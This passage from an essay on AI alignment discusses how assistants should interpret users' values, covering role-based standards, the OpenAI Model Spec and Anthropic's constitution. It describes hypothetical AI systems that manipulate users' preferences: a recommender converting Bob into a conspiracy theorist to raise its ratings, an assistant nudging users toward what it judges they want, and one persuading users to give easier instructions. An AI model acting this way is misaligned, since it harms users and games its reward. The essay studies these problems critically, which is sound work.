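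Such an assistant could tell Ella how long a dinner would delay the flat and what she would lose by moving to the town, and leave the rest to her. It wouldn't have to decide between Jones and Brown.

In the notation Aligned(G_A, V_H), this replaces Ella's values, V_H, with a public standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback already works this way. The people who compare answers usually judge how well an answer follows instructions, or how truthful or harmless it is, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The model then learns an approximation of those standards, even if its developers say they are aligning it with human preferences.

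Critics can object that people also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Some will want one that protects them from their own lapses, and others one that never interferes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't give a definitive list of standards and that society will have to settle them together. Critics can also object that an assistant can't respect Ella's values without some idea of what they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that learning what each user prefers is a separate task from learning how to help in light of those preferences.

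The separation is useful because people can often agree more easily on a role than on a person's values. Jones and Brown disagree about Ella, but both could agree that her bank shouldn't choose where she lives. This proposal is the most useful of these when someone's values are indeterminate, because it includes guidance for that situation. It is less clear about how an assistant can let Ella's values develop without manipulating her, because that requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

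### When the AI changes the evidence

Carroll and colleagues show that that line is hard to draw. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends content to a man called Bob. At each step it can leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each one at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original preferences.

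If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, leaving him alone earns 0. The total is −100 after one conspiracy theory, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead will do best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks work roughly this way, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

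Other ways of scoring the system also have problems:

- If it goes by Bob's preferences at the end, it has a reason to convert him straight away, because his original objection no longer counts.
- If it goes by his preferences at the start, it leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and win him back if he ever loses interest.
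- If it considers only the next step, it won't convert Bob, but such systems can have a reason to show clickbait, which people enjoy at first and later resent.
- If it may do only what both versions of Bob prefer to inaction, it can't do anything.

An AI that goes by someone's original preferences can still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will turn him into someone who no longer has it.

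They compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each one either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. They assume the AI already knows what Bob would want in each state, so better inference wouldn't solve the problem. They also note that the same numbers fit a different story in which the influence seems good. For example, Bob might dread his first session at a gym and love every one after that. Most people would approve of a trainer who persuaded him to go to the first one, so their objection to the conspiracy theories must come from something that isn't in the numbers.

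For an interpretivist, the AI is also changing the evidence that makes an attribution of values correct. If an AI's goal doesn't match Bob's values, developers can create a match by changing the goal, or the AI can create one by changing what Bob says and chooses until a correct interpretation of him fits its goal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that definitions of alignment based on the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its way by shaping what they want.

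A realist can say that manipulation sometimes changes Bob's clicks without changing his values. An interpretivist can say something similar if the interpreter may consider how Bob came to behave as he does. But Bob's history may not give the interpreter a reason to discount his new interest. Under Lewis's principles of humanity, the interpreter considers which attitudes would be reasonable for someone who has lived Bob's life, and a taste for conspiracy theories is easy to understand after months of such recommendations. To discount it, the interpreter needs a further assumption, such as that values count for less if someone else instilled them for their own purposes.

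Even a well-meaning designer might be tempted to change someone's preferences. In his agenda, Armstrong suggests that if we were confident the combined utility function was fairly safe, we might want the AI to nudge the person subtly towards it, because people tend to object when a machine tells them what they really want. If the nudging worked, the person's later behaviour would seem to confirm that the AI had been right about her.

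Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for a way to remove the motive for such influence. An assistant rewarded for carrying out its instructions, whatever they are, will earn more over a day if it persuades its user to give easier ones. They suggest designing the assistant to have preferences about how to carry out its current instructions but none between situations with different instructions, so that it gains nothing by changing what the user asks for. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale. The design also wouldn't stop an assistant from changing people by accident.

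### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to consider an instruction's wording and the intention behind it, including goals the user probably has but hasn't stated. A model asked to clean up someone's desktop, for example, shouldn't delete all the files. If the intention is unclear, the model should give an answer that fits several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.

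The rules are stricter when a model acts on someone's behalf. If the person's goals or values are unclear, it should try to minimise the expected harm from mistakes that can't be undone. In one example, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead so the user can get them back. A model also mustn't go beyond what the user has agreed to, even for the user's own good. It can advise a user about a quarrel with a colleague but can't message the colleague on its own initiative. Under these rules, an assistant couldn't move Ella to the town without her agreement, whether Jones or Brown is right about her.

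For ambiguous requests, OpenAI tells models to presume that users mean well and have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. Without evidence to the contrary, models should also presume that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth, self-actualisation and the flourishing of humanity. These presumptions resemble Davidson's charity and Lewis's principles of humanity, and they invite the same objection, that an interpreter may misread people with unusual values. OpenAI answers that they are only defaults, which give way to instructions and evidence. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) also adds principles specifically for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

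The Model Spec deals with influence mainly by limiting the goals a model may have. Models mustn't pursue revenue for OpenAI, so if a user on the free plan says money is tight, the model shouldn't push her to upgrade. In the announcement of an earlier version, OpenAI also said that models should work to understand users' goals and avoid steering them with an agenda. These rules would forbid a plan to convert Bob, but they give less guidance on an assistant that changes someone's tastes just by being helpful every day.

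OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company still writes such rules down as its models get better at working things out for themselves. A model rarely knows a user's whole situation or intentions, and intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. Writing the rules down fits the relocation thesis, since it puts some of OpenAI's normative assumptions where people can examine and dispute them.

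Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have, and is the final authority for its training. Anthropic says it wrote the document primarily for Claude, and that the document explains the reasons for those values and what being helpful means. OpenAI wrote its document mainly for people. It wants a model's goals to come from the rules and instructions it receives, and doesn't want the model to pursue the good of humanity as a goal of its own. Anthropic wants Claude to have values as well as rules and instructions to follow.

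With its 2026 explanation, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. It reports that its models have followed the rules better over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from testing older models against newer rules. These tests can show whether a model interprets users as OpenAI intends, but checking whether it interprets them correctly would require a separate record of what each user wanted. Testers could interview users afterwards, but they would still have to decide whether to interview Ella at dinner or the next morning.
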